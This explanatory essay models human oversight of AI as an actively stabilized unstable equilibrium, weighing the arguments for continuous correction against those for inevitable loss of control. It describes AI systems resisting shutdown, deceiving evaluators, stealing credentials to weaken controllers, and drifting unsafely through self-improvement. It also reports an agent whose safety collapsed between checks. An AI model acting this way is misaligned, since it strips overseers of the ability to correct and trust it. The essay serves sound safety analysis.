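# Can human oversight of more capable AI work as an actively stabilized unstable equilibrium?

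## Unstable equilibria, feedback and what they stand for in AI oversight

An actively stabilized unstable equilibrium is a state that a system would drift away from by itself and stays in only because something keeps correcting it. The standard example is a stick balanced upright on an open palm. Whenever the person sees the stick lean, they move their hand back under it, and if they stop, it falls. AI oversight means watching what AI systems do and stepping in when they do something their developers, users or governments do not want. Researchers disagree about whether people can keep doing this well as the systems become more capable. One possible answer is that human control of AI is like the balanced stick, in that it would decay if left alone, but people could maintain it for years by correcting it quickly and strongly enough.

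Åström and Murray (2006) point out in *Feedback Systems* that the Wright brothers' early aeroplane was unstable and that its pilot had to correct it continuously. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was too unstable for a pilot to control unaided for long, so computers made the corrections. Whether people can oversee AI through similar continuous corrections depends partly on facts about AI and partly on mathematics that engineers worked out for machines like these.

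### Stable, neutral and unstable equilibria

An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays as long as nothing disturbs it. Åström and Murray call an equilibrium stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it over time. A hanging pendulum with some friction in its pivot is asymptotically stable, because after a small push it swings back to rest. Without friction, it would keep swinging through the same small arc forever, which engineers call neutral stability. An equilibrium is unstable if every region around it, however small, contains some starting points from which the system moves away.

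A pendulum balanced upright on its pivot is the textbook example of an unstable equilibrium. In theory it can stay there indefinitely, but in practice any external disturbance makes it fall, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Example* notes.

Near the balance point, a stick's lean grows exponentially, because the further the stick leans, the faster it falls. For an idealized stick with all its mass at the top, the growth rate is provably p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the length of the stick (Stein, 2003). For a stick one metre long, p is about 3.1 per second and a small lean doubles in 0.22 seconds. For a 25-centimetre stick, it doubles in 0.11 seconds. Shorter sticks are therefore harder to balance, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer. Engineers estimate that the X-29 aircraft had a growth rate of up to 6 per second in some flight conditions, and Stein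 compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

### The feedback loop and a simple model

Control engineers describe all such arrangements with the same few parts. The plant is the system being controlled, and a sensor measures its state. The controller compares that measurement with the set-point, which is the target state, and works out a correction for an actuator to carry out. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) treat the eye as the sensor and the brain as the controller, which acts through the force of the arm. Random error affects both vision and movement.

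Feedback means that the correction depends on what the sensor has just measured. Working out every hand movement beforehand fails with an unstable plant, because anything left out of the plan, however slight, grows exponentially. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture considers the case in which someone knows every disturbance exactly in advance, but dismisses it as unreasonable. By analogy, if human control of AI is unstable, training a system once, judging it safe and leaving it unattended would fail for the same reason.

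The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = p·x + u + w

Here x is the deviation, meaning the distance from the set-point, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The growth rate p, which engineers call the unstable pole, is positive for an unstable plant. The correction is u. The last term, w, stands for disturbances, the pushes that nobody chose. (A real stick needs two quantities, its angle and its speed of rotation; the equation keeps only the part of the motion that grows.)

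With no correction and no disturbance, x grows as e^(p·t) and doubles every T = ln 2 / p ≈ 0.69 / p. A controller that pushes back in proportion to the deviation applies u = −k·x, where the gain k is the strength of the response per unit of deviation. The equation becomes dx/dt = (p − k)·x + w. A deviation now shrinks if k exceeds p, and still grows, but more slowly, if k is less than p.

In an invented example, a deviation doubles every six months, so p is about 0.116 per month. Without correction, a deviation of 1 grows to 4 after one year and 16 after two. A gain of 0.1 per month slows the growth, so the deviation is only 1.2 after a year. It is still growing and will reach 2 within four years, but the slow growth could easily be mistaken for success. A gain of 0.3 per month reduces the deviation to about 0.11 after a year.

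If the disturbance w adds a steady 0.05 per month, the deviation never reaches zero. With k above p, it settles at w/(k − p), which is 0.27 for a gain of 0.3 and about 11 for a gain of 0.12. A controller barely stronger than the instability is therefore stabilizing in the mathematical sense but may be of no practical use. An uncorrected deviation also looks less serious early on than it is. At the same growth rate, a deviation of 0.01 takes 40 months to reach 1 and only another six to reach 2.

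All of this can be proved from the equation if the controller measures x exactly, acts instantly and has unlimited force. Real controllers fall short on all three, and delay in particular means the useful gain has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

The equation also simplifies the plant. Åström and Murray use the same growth term for an animal population, but add a second term that makes growth level off as the population approaches the size its environment can support. Exponential growth therefore describes the plant only near the balance point. The simplification is sound there because, by a general theorem, a system is unstable at an equilibrium if its linear approximation there is unstable.

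### What the terms stand for in AI oversight

Several authors have already described AI oversight in these terms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that safety engineers use for systems made up of people and machines. In that method, a controller must keep the system within certain limits, called safety constraints, and an accident counts as a failure of control. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, needs formal control theory, and it lists controls at every level from training settings to governance protocols for society. The mapping below compares AI oversight with the stick.

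| Term | Balanced stick | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | the stick | AI systems and the process that develops and deploys them |
| Set-point | upright | overseers can correct the AI whenever they choose |
| Deviation (x) | angle of lean | how far things have moved from that state |
| Disturbance (w) | draughts, a trembling hand | an unexpected ability in a new model, a rival's release, a leaked password |
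| Sensor | the eye | evaluations, monitoring, interpretability |
| Controller | the brain | developers, outside evaluators and regulators, with their tools |
| Actuator | arm and hand | retraining, restricting access, shutdown |

Evaluations are tests that developers or outside bodies run on a model, often before its release. Monitoring means following what AI systems do while they work. Interpretability research tries to infer what a model is computing from its internal activity. Among the corrective actions, retraining changes the model itself, restricting access takes away its users, tools or credentials, and shutdown ends its operation. The correction u is the combined effect of all such actions on x, and it is much less tangible than the force of an arm.

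The controller in the table consists of several layers. Barrett and colleagues describe people who control an AI system directly, with managers, executives, regulators and the legal system in layers above them. The plant that each layer controls includes the layer below it. At any level, people can fail to make a necessary correction, make an unnecessary one, make one at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to overcome, since AI systems can act much faster than the humans who control them. In one of their scenarios, an AI system with goals of its own complies with a kill switch only where that does not interfere with those goals. This has no counterpart in stick balancing, since a stick does not resist the hand, and the difference is one of several reasons to doubt how far the mapping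 holds.

The weakest entry is x, because there is no agreed unit for how far people have moved from being able to correct an AI system, whereas an engineer can measure a lean in degrees. One could measure the share of harmful actions that monitors miss in tests, the hours a complete shutdown would take, or the number of essential services that would fail if the AI were switched off, but these quantities need not rise together.

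Changing the unit of x from hours to minutes leaves p unchanged, because x still doubles in the same time. Measuring a different quantity can change p. If one measure rises as the square of another, for example, its growth rate is twice as high. Until people agree on what x measures, p has no agreed value, and a doubling time of six months can only serve as an illustration. But a change of measure like this doesn't change the sign of p, so one can still ask whether human control decays or recovers when people stop attending to it, even without a number for how fast.

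### A slow loop and a fast loop

AI is corrected in two loops that run at very different speeds. The slow loop runs across generations of models. Developers evaluate a new model, find a fault, change the training or hold back the release, and see the result in the next model some months later. Regulators act in this loop too. The fast loop runs around AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers or a company's software. A monitor flags a suspicious command, a person or a program blocks it or withdraws the agent's credentials, and the cycle takes minutes to days.

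Barrett and colleagues draw a separate control system for each phase of an AI system's life. They analyze only the operating phase in detail, which is roughly the fast loop, and leave out systems that modify their own training. This exclusion matters because an AI system that helps build its successor is part of the plant in both loops.

Each loop has its own x, p and k. In the fast loop, the deviation might be the amount of an agent's work that nobody can readily undo. If that amount doubled every hour, the growth rate would be about 4,400 times the one in the six-month example, and a response that holds the slow loop steady would not stabilize the fast one. The loops also depend on each other. The people who train the next model use incidents among agents at work as sensor readings, and they decide which monitors and permissions the fast loop will have.

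### Being in control, and how control differs from oversight

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) consider such definitions too narrow because they cover power over the AI but not what people want that power for. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise even though it reliably happens. By this definition, the person balancing the stick controls it, but nobody controls a system that stays in a stable equilibrium without attention, even if its state is satisfactory. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example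 when AI-generated false evidence swamps a court.

Chin and colleagues add that it matters who has control and at what level. A company may be in control of its agents while the public has no say in what the company does with them. The model needs only a narrower definition, in which the overseers are in control as long as x lies in the recoverable region and they remain free to choose the set-point. The recoverable region is the set of deviations from which the corrective force they have can still bring the plant back. The second condition comes from the wider definition, and the equation does not show when it fails. An institution that holds a target perfectly but can no longer change it is not in control in this sense.

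Oversight differs from control, though many policy documents use the words interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose that control acts at the operational level, before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event, and often serves to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent the next one. They class programmed limits and shutdown as control, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as oversight. An alarm that alerts a person to odd behaviour is also oversight, while the intervention that follows it is control.

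Manheim and Homewood conclude from this that oversight can prevent a failure only with some means of control behind it. The equation gives the same result, since x grows at the rate p when u is zero, no matter how precisely somebody measures it. "AI oversight" commonly refers to both monitoring and control, but only the part that ends in a correction enters the model as u.

Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system from outside if the system is only the line, but if it includes the inspector, the inspection is part of how the system controls its output. The same choice applies to the slow and fast loops. A review of what an agent did last month comes too late to control that agent. But if it leads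 developers to train the next model differently, it is a correction in the slow loop, and whether it comes in time depends on how fast x is growing there.

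## The case that continuous correction can keep people in control

Some researchers who expect human control of AI to weaken without upkeep still think people can keep it by correcting AI systems along the way, without having to get them exactly right at the start. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this case in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor, which then does the same. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely in a fixed phase of training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Millidge argues that even a very good fixed phase cannot keep a system aligned if the system goes on changing afterwards, so developers would have to keep measuring and correcting it.

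According to *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, but people still chose the goals, and no AI system could design its successor alone. Continuous correction is meant to stop the rare misalignment in today's models from compounding as models build their successors, a risk that Anthropic warns about.

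### Steering instead of aiming

Millidge imagines a world in which engineers try to reach Mars without steering, by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Turbulence and small variations in thrust turn the rocket slightly, and it misses Mars by millions of kilometres. Scientists there could prove that no launch is exact enough and conclude that nobody can travel to Mars, but their proof would apply only to rockets that cannot steer. Millidge sees the same mistake in the traditional fear that any small error in an AI's values will grow once it starts to improve itself, so developers must get those values exactly right beforehand.

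Mars missions rely even less on the launch angle than Millidge suggests. NASA JPL's *InSight Steers Toward Mars* explains that NASA aims the rocket slightly away from Mars so that its upper stage, which is not cleaned as carefully as the lander, does not carry microbes there. At most six corrections then guide the lander to the planet. Before firing the thrusters on the spacecraft carrying the Perseverance rover, navigators estimated where it was and where it would be, according to NASA JPL.

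A coasting spacecraft needs so few corrections because its position error grows roughly in proportion to time. An error of one metre per second in its speed puts it roughly 18,000 kilometres off course after seven months. The lean of a balanced stick, if uncorrected, doubles again and again. Navigators also know the laws of motion that govern the spacecraft. The Mars example supports Millidge's point that correction can replace perfect aim, but the X-29 is better evidence that correction can stabilize an unstable system.

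An older version of the argument comes from work on value learning, which tries to make AI systems infer what people want. New technology will change people's circumstances, and with them what people want, in ways that nobody can predict. An AI system that learned their preferences only once would gradually become out of date, so it needs a way to keep learning from people. In control terms, the set-point moves as well as the plant. Supporters of this version acknowledge that an AI pursuing its current estimate of what people want has a reason to disable whatever updates that estimate, since the updated AI would pursue something else.

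### What feedback makes easier

Millidge claims that feedback makes the starting point matter less. Suppose that, in the simple model, two AI projects begin with deviations of 1 and 2, and an uncorrected deviation doubles every six months. After two years without correction, the gap between the projects grows from 1 to 16. With a corrective gain of 0.3 per month, it shrinks to about 0.01. This result follows from an equation that assumes unlimited corrective force, so in practice it can hold only inside the recoverable region. Millidge accepts such a limit, since no controller can save a rocket launched straight at the ground. Millidge thinks some current models, such as Claude, may be aligned well enough to start inside the region.

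Feedback can also work with a poor model of the system being controlled. Engineers often use PID controllers, which respond to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, on systems they can describe only roughly. In the simple model, overseers who choose a gain of 0.3 because they believe the doubling time is six months will still prevent runaway growth if it is really two and a half months. However, under a steady disturbance of 0.05 per month, the deviation will settle at about 2.2, instead of the 0.27 expected with a six-month doubling time.

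The overseers do have to know which direction their corrections will move the system. In Millidge's example, turning up a dial labelled "go left" has to send the vehicle left. If a retraining method meant to reduce the deviation increases it just as strongly, the growth rate becomes p + k, and the deviation doubles every 1.7 months instead of every six.

Millidge's boldest claim is that controllers can be much simpler than the systems they control. A thermostat keeps a room warm without modeling how air moves through it. A PID controller can balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. Hunger and thirst are fairly simple signals that guide much of what animals do. Millidge infers that relatively "dumb" systems, perhaps the best AI of the near future, might control superintelligent ones.

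These examples don't show that much. A room is a stable plant, because without heating its temperature settles at the outdoor temperature. A cart-pole is unstable, but its designer knows its equations and can calculate a suitable gain beforehand, and the pole doesn't counter the motor or mislead the sensor. Only hunger controls a plant that can get around it, as people do when they fast or take an appetite suppressant. Millidge concedes that this kind of control is not entirely foolproof.

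Control theory offers some guarantees against adversaries. In the simple model, if no push is ever larger than W, even an adversary who chooses every push cannot hold the deviation appreciably above W/(k − p), the level where it settles under a steady push of W. This theorem covers only the adversary's pushes, and assumes that the sensor measures x correctly, that the adversary cannot weaken the controller and that W never rises. An AI system that deceives its evaluators or steals the overseers' passwords would break these assumptions.

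### What the loop would need

Millidge lists four things that a feedback loop around a self-improving AI would need: sensors, actuators, a defined target and a short delay.

The sensors would be evaluations, interpretability tools and simulated situations that test the system's behaviour, and developers would run them after every round of self-improvement. In principle, developers have unusually good access to the system they are controlling, because they hold its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can record all of its internal activity. Millidge acknowledges that they would need significant advances in interpretability to use this access to learn what the system is trying to do.

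Developers have many possible actuators, including further training, direct editing of the weights, and activation steering (adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs). Together, these methods would have to cover every direction in which the AI system might drift. For linear systems, it is a theorem that no controller can stabilize a system that is unstable in a direction the actuators cannot influence.

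The target has to be precise enough for a computer to calculate how far the system is from it. One reader objected in a reply to Millidge's post that people have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to measure the distance to it.

The delay before each correction has to be short compared with the time a round of self-improvement takes. Millidge expects each round to take weeks or months if it involves retraining a model, which would leave time for people to take part. Developers could also pause between rounds. But Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code.

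*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, gives a further reason to expect correction to work. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort put into them. If so, developers can test their safety methods at each stage and find mistaken assumptions as they appear, and they do not need methods that work on arbitrarily capable AI. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. If AI doubles the speed of research, developers go through the same stages in half the time, so a deviation that grows by a given amount per stage has twice the growth rate p. The plan therefore expects that AI will have to help with the monitoring.

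Small steps also matter to another of Millidge's arguments, that control helps to sustain itself. A controller that keeps the plant near its set-point keeps it where simple approximations work, and the controller uses those approximations to keep it there. This reasoning is sound while disturbances are small, but one large jump could move the plant to where the approximations fail.

Millidge also hopes that the AI itself will help, since a well-aligned AI would want to stay aligned. It should therefore accept pauses and might assist with the corrections. In the simple model, its help would add to k. But this help depends on the AI being aligned, so it could fade as the deviation grows and the overseers need it more. Another reply to the post says that pessimists worry about an AI that has the wrong goals from the start and accepts correction only while it is too weak to resist.

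### Using the mathematics itself

Millidge uses control theory mainly as a way of thinking about the problem. In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier calls for using the mathematics of control theory as well, and points out that results from tests of particular models are hard to compare or generalize. Perrier's "Alignment Control Stack" divides the places where people can intervene into ten layers. The lowest four run from hardware to model design, the middle three cover training, outputs and interpretability, and the top three cover human preferences, groups of interacting agents, and society.

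Each layer has its own measurements and controls, and a fault in one can require a correction in another. For instance, if regulators find that a model harms the public, its developers may have to change the training data.

A worked example connects the training layer with the output layer. With θ for the model's weights, its two equations are

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·θ(t) + v(t)

At each step t, the developer's correction u and random training noise ξ both shift the weights. The developer sees only a score y, such as a measure of how toxic the outputs are. This score depends on the weights through fixed coefficients c and includes measurement noise v. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, estimates the weights from the score, and the controller uses that estimate to choose the correction. Under a theorem called the separation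 principle, the designer can find the best estimator and the best controller separately and still get the best combination.

The example is too easy a test of whether people could stabilize an unstable plant. Without corrections or noise, the weights stay where they are, so p is zero. Noise makes them wander, but deviations don't make themselves grow. A single score also detects drift only in the direction that affects it, so noise in every other direction accumulates undetected.

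Perrier expects critics to say that models with billions of parameters are too complex for this approach. Perrier replies that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for uncertain systems, where even a rough model can give useful limits on risk. Critics may also say that an AI will find loopholes in any formal target. Perrier answers that every method based on optimization has this problem, and that some control methods explicitly plan for the worst case. These replies make a fair case that suitable mathematics exists. To apply it, researchers would need manageable but accurate equations for how AI agents behave and change, which Perrier lists as future work.

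### A small test over cycles of self-improvement

The closest thing to an experiment on this kind of correction is a small study, *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026). It had the language model Qwen3-8B repeatedly improve its answers to 189 tasks, split equally among programming problems, school mathematics problems, and questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. In each cycle, the system scored the latest answer and checked it against rules, such as a ban on invented facts. It then gave the model a new prompt that listed any broken rules and asked for a better answer. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

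The main sensor was a "Goal Drift Index", which measured how far an answer had moved from the model's first answer. It combined changes in meaning, the statistical distribution of outputs, structure and vocabulary, with the most weight on meaning. Sahoo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.44 using a few calibration tasks on which people had judged whether the answers had drifted. A run ended if the index passed the threshold, an answer met none of the rules, the model seemed likely to lose its earlier gains, quality stopped changing, or the run reached 20 cycles.

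| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Mean drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. More than half of the broken rules involved fabrication. Some of the reported figures conflict. The share of tasks that converged is given as both 27.5% and 91.5%, but the stated count of 173 out of 189 fits only the higher figure. The calibration set is given as both six and 18 tasks.

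It isn't clear that the safeguards kept the drift low, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same cycles without them. They think unmonitored runs would probably drift more. But the deviation rose and then leveled off, which a stable system under a steady push would also do without a controller, so the results don't show whether p was positive.

The index is also an imperfect measure of alignment. It registers drift when a model corrects a wrong first answer, but none when a model starts out misaligned and does not change. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and add that a system built to evade the index might succeed. They recommend their method for moderate gains in capability but consider it insufficient by itself.

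Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied self-improvement that changes a model's weights. In one test, models trained for 200 steps on programming tasks they had generated themselves. Their rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell gradually, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one such model, a short round of safety training afterwards raised the rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

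This was a single late correction, whereas Millidge proposes frequent early ones, which can work much better. In the simple model with a six-month doubling time, a deviation of 1 grows to 16 in two years. If each correction removes a tenth of the deviation, one correction at the end reduces it to 14.4, while monthly corrections hold it to about 1.3. Shao and colleagues did not test whether repeated safety training would work this well on a real model.

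Frequent correction also works less well if the deviation grows suddenly. In another test, Shao and colleagues had a customer-service agent learn from a memory of its past conversations, and they checked its safety every ten rounds. It behaved consistently until the check at round 60 showed that its safety had collapsed. In the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

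## The case that faster and more capable AI cannot be kept under control

The customer-service agent went wrong in the gap between two checks. If AI systems work much faster than the people who check them, more will happen between checks, and some researchers conclude that people won't be able to keep control at all. Yampolskiy (2022) drew on several fields in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and noted that nobody had formally established that they could. The main recent statement of this view is *Control Inversion* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

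Aguirre writes about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. Tools give power to their users, but Aguirre expects AI to do this less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, and to absorb power that people now hold. Winning a race to superintelligence would therefore determine only who released it, because the winner would not possess it for long, if at all.

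### Five requirements for meaningful control

Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment, because an AI could share people's goals and still leave them unable to change its course. For control to be meaningful, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

In the simple model, understanding the system corresponds to sensing, and changing its goals corresponds to choosing a new set-point. Overrides and shutdown are corrections, and limits on behaviour should keep the deviation inside the recoverable region. Having only some of these five may help little. For example, an emergency switch doesn't help an operator who can't tell that there is an emergency.

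Supporters of continuous correction could argue, from Millidge's thermostat example, that overseers need to know how far an AI has drifted but not how it thinks. However, a thermostat has a thermometer, and nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI's goals, so for now overseers would have to understand a good deal about a system just to measure its drift.

Aguirre also puts the burden of proof on developers. Governments have put enormous effort into keeping control of their most powerful weapons, and Aguirre wants others to demand clear, workable plans from anyone building superintelligence.

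### Control as a contest

Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. An AI system with its own goals has a reason to resist correction, so overseers would be trying to restrain an opponent that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Aguirre expects the overseers to lose, whatever constraints they impose at the start, and cites deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown in existing AI systems as early evidence.

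In the simple model's six-month example, with pushes of at most 0.05 per month, such an opponent could lower the controller's gain from 0.3 to 0.12 and raise the ceiling on the deviation from 0.27 to about 11 without pushing any harder. If it lowered the gain below 0.116, there would be no ceiling. These results follow from the model's equation, but whether AI systems will want to weaken their controllers is an empirical question. Millidge expects a well-aligned system to help its controllers instead.

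### The slow chief executive

Aguirre answers that reply by arguing that even if developers achieved perfect alignment, people would think so much more slowly and simply than a superintelligence that control would be impossible or meaningless. Aguirre compares people in that position to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth the speed of their rapidly growing company.

| Executive's time | Company's time |
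|---|---|
| Five minutes to answer a question | just over 4 hours |
| A one-hour meeting | 50 hours |
| An eight-hour working day, or a night's sleep | 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks |
| A full day and night | 50 days |
| A week | 50 weeks |

If the company's staff also slept and took weekends off, 400 hours would be a little under two and a half weeks of their lives, but AI systems can work around the clock. If a question reaches the executive at five on Friday afternoon and the executive answers at nine on Monday morning, more than four months have passed for the AI systems.

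The executive also has too little time. If the company needs one hour of the executive's time per company day, it needs 50 hours every 24 hours. An executive who works eight hours a day could cover 16% of that, and a smaller share each month as the company grows.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, describes how well-meaning staff who can't wait for the executive develop procedures for getting around the delay, until the company can run at its own pace. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive". In the simple model, the gain k falls without anyone intending to weaken it. The executive may still sign every document, but many of them will concern things that have already happened. By the definition that Chin and colleagues use, this isn't control, because the outcome was a foregone conclusion.

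Suppose that a deviation doubles every six months of company time. For the executive, it doubles about every three and a half days, so it grows almost fourfold between weekly meetings. The executive would have to correct it about every 15 hours to match the monthly corrections that nearly held such a deviation steady in the earlier example.

Speed causes this trouble only because some things speed up more than others. If p, k and the disturbances all became 50 times larger, the equation would have the same solution in a fiftieth of the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a uniform acceleration would likewise leave the course of history unchanged, but that people and many of their institutions don't accelerate along with technology. It imagines all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty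 minutes a day. That is about a tenth of normal waking time, a much smaller handicap than the executive's, but people would still have less time to understand each development and be under more pressure to act quickly.

The factor of 50 is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) suggests that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. However, a company's board of directors may meet only a few times a year and still keep some control over the thousands of decisions made between meetings, because it approves the budget and can dismiss the chief executive. It also relies on accountants and auditors who work at the company's pace. A slow overseer can apparently keep control of a few large choices if it has faster helpers it can trust. To oversee AI, those helpers would probably have to be AI systems too.

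Being slower than the AI also doesn't by itself mean that people are losing ground, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Suppose that important new capabilities reach deployment at intervals of τ_AI and that people need a time τ_response to assess each one and respond adequately. If

τ_AI < τ_response

then new capabilities arrive before people have dealt with the last ones. But existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may delay deployment until further controls are ready. The gap between capability and control widens if

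dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt

where C_AI stands for the capability of AI and C_control for the capability of the controls.

For example, suppose a new capability arrives every three months, each one requires one unit of new safeguards, and a response takes six months. Overseers who add three units with each response are catching up, since they need only two, while those who add one fall another unit behind every six months. This comparison leaves out one effect of delay, which is that an existing deviation in an unstable system keeps growing while the overseers prepare their response.

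### Competition and the speed of self-improvement

Aguirre's remaining argument is that control is harder to keep because companies and countries are racing each other, businesses save money by delegating more to AI, and AI systems might spread by themselves. A company that checks everything its agents do will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. In the simple model, competition lowers k when developers cut back on checking, and raises p when they speed up development. Many corrections can't reach copies of an AI on computers that its developer doesn't run, and the more people depend on a system, the more they lose by shutting it down.

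Governments and companies could ease these pressures by agreement, unlike the limit on how fast people can think. *Control Inversion* recommends no policies, but *Keep the Future Human* proposes, for example, limiting the computation for training an AI model to 10²⁷ operations and the computation for running it to 10²⁰ operations per second. Such limits would mainly affect p, by slowing the growth in capability, and would give overseers time to increase k.

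Aguirre thinks there may be little time for this. Aguirre expects superintelligence to follow much faster than people commonly assume once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. Even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such fast transitions. It compares a regular agent with a superintelligent one in simulated scenarios. When the remaining tasks were easy, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast, because even random attempts soon succeeded. When 75% of the options were noise, it was 7.5 times as fast. Its own time had hardly changed, from 12 steps to 13, but the regular agent had slowed down because it wasted time on unproductive hypotheses.

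A superintelligence would therefore have a large advantage only where there are many misleading hypotheses to rule out. In the physical world, ruling them out takes experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. A fast takeoff needs both a large advantage and a short timescale, which are hard to combine in the physical world.

This result comes from a simulation, and the limit it describes is weaker for software, where an AI can run many tests at once. The simulation is also less reassuring about oversight than about sudden breakthroughs, because the regular agent falls furthest behind on the hard tasks, and overseers are in the regular agent's position. But slow experiments would at least give overseers time. If each of 13 steps takes a week, they have three months to notice and intervene.

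### Losing control to weaker AI

Chin and colleagues argue that people could lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. They give four conditions for being in control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the parts of their organization must pursue compatible goals.

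Each condition can fail even without an intelligent opponent. A group may be unable to agree on a goal or keep pursuing one it cannot reach. Measurements can be biased, too coarse or out of date. Decision-makers may fail to decide or stick to rigid rules, and a sound intervention can come at the wrong time or in the wrong place. An organization with plenty of force may still react too slowly to use it.

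In a hypothetical example, a benefits office lets an ordinary AI system decide claims and judges it by how quickly it closes them. The system wrongly refuses 500 claims a week. Managers see only monthly averages, which hide individual errors, and appeals staff can correct only 50 cases a week, so uncorrected refusals rise by 450 a week. This growth is linear, not exponential, so the plant isn't unstable in the simple model's sense, but the office has still lost control of who receives benefits.

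Chin and colleagues think that losses of this kind have been possible for a long time. Their framework also gives more reason for hope than Aguirre's, because people who lose control at a lower level may keep it at a higher one. They don't need direct control of AI systems as long as they can still set and reach their own goals. Aguirre's five requirements all concern power over the AI itself. The slow executive fails most of them, but might still be in control in the wider sense if the company reliably did what the executive wanted and changed course on request. Aguirre could answer that an executive who cannot follow what the company is doing cannot know whether it meets those conditions.

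### A possible path through proof

Aguirre concedes that controlled superintelligence may be technically possible. Developers would have to build systems with extreme care, formally verify them (prove mathematically that they have stated properties), and expand their capability gradually. To do this, developers would have to reverse nearly all of their current priorities and practices.

*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed this idea before Aguirre's essay. It argued that advanced AI would soon help people build AGI that provably meets their requirements, and that no other path could guarantee safe control. *Keep the Future Human* gives the example of proving that a person can shut a program down. It asks for the kind of guarantees used in other safety-critical industries, which include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Programmers can already prove simple properties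 of short programs. Aguirre hopes that AI-powered proof software will extend this to the programs that surround an AI model, and even to the model itself.

Aguirre's path resembles continuous correction. Developers would check the system, increase its capability a little and check again, much as Millidge proposes to do after each round of self-improvement. But they would rely on proofs, whereas Millidge would accept good measurements after each step.

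Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AGI can meet three conditions at once: approving every safe system, never approving an unsafe one, and finishing in a practical amount of time. Part of the proof rests on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

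The theorem does not rule out a checker that never approves an unsafe system and approves some useful ones, but also rejects many safe ones. Developers could write programs to pass it, though they might have to make them less general. Self-improving AI adds a further difficulty, since Gumbau Mezquita also derives limits on verifying that a certified property survives once a system modifies itself.

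### Measurable points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that people could measure, at least roughly, once they agree on what x stands for. These quantities have to be judged together. For example, a deviation that doubles in a week may be manageable if a correction takes an hour, while one that doubles in a year may not be manageable if a correction takes three years.

| Quantity | Case against lasting control | Case for continuous correction | What people could measure |
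|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (p) | AI soon improves itself quickly | Progress comes in small steps, and experiments take time | How fast x doubles when nobody intervenes |
| Delay (τ) | People think and decide too slowly | Retraining takes weeks or months, and developers can pause | Time from the start of a fault to a working correction |
| Response capacity | People can attend to only a small share of what AI does | Simple controllers and AI helpers can do most of the work | Share of AI actions that overseers can check and correct in a day |
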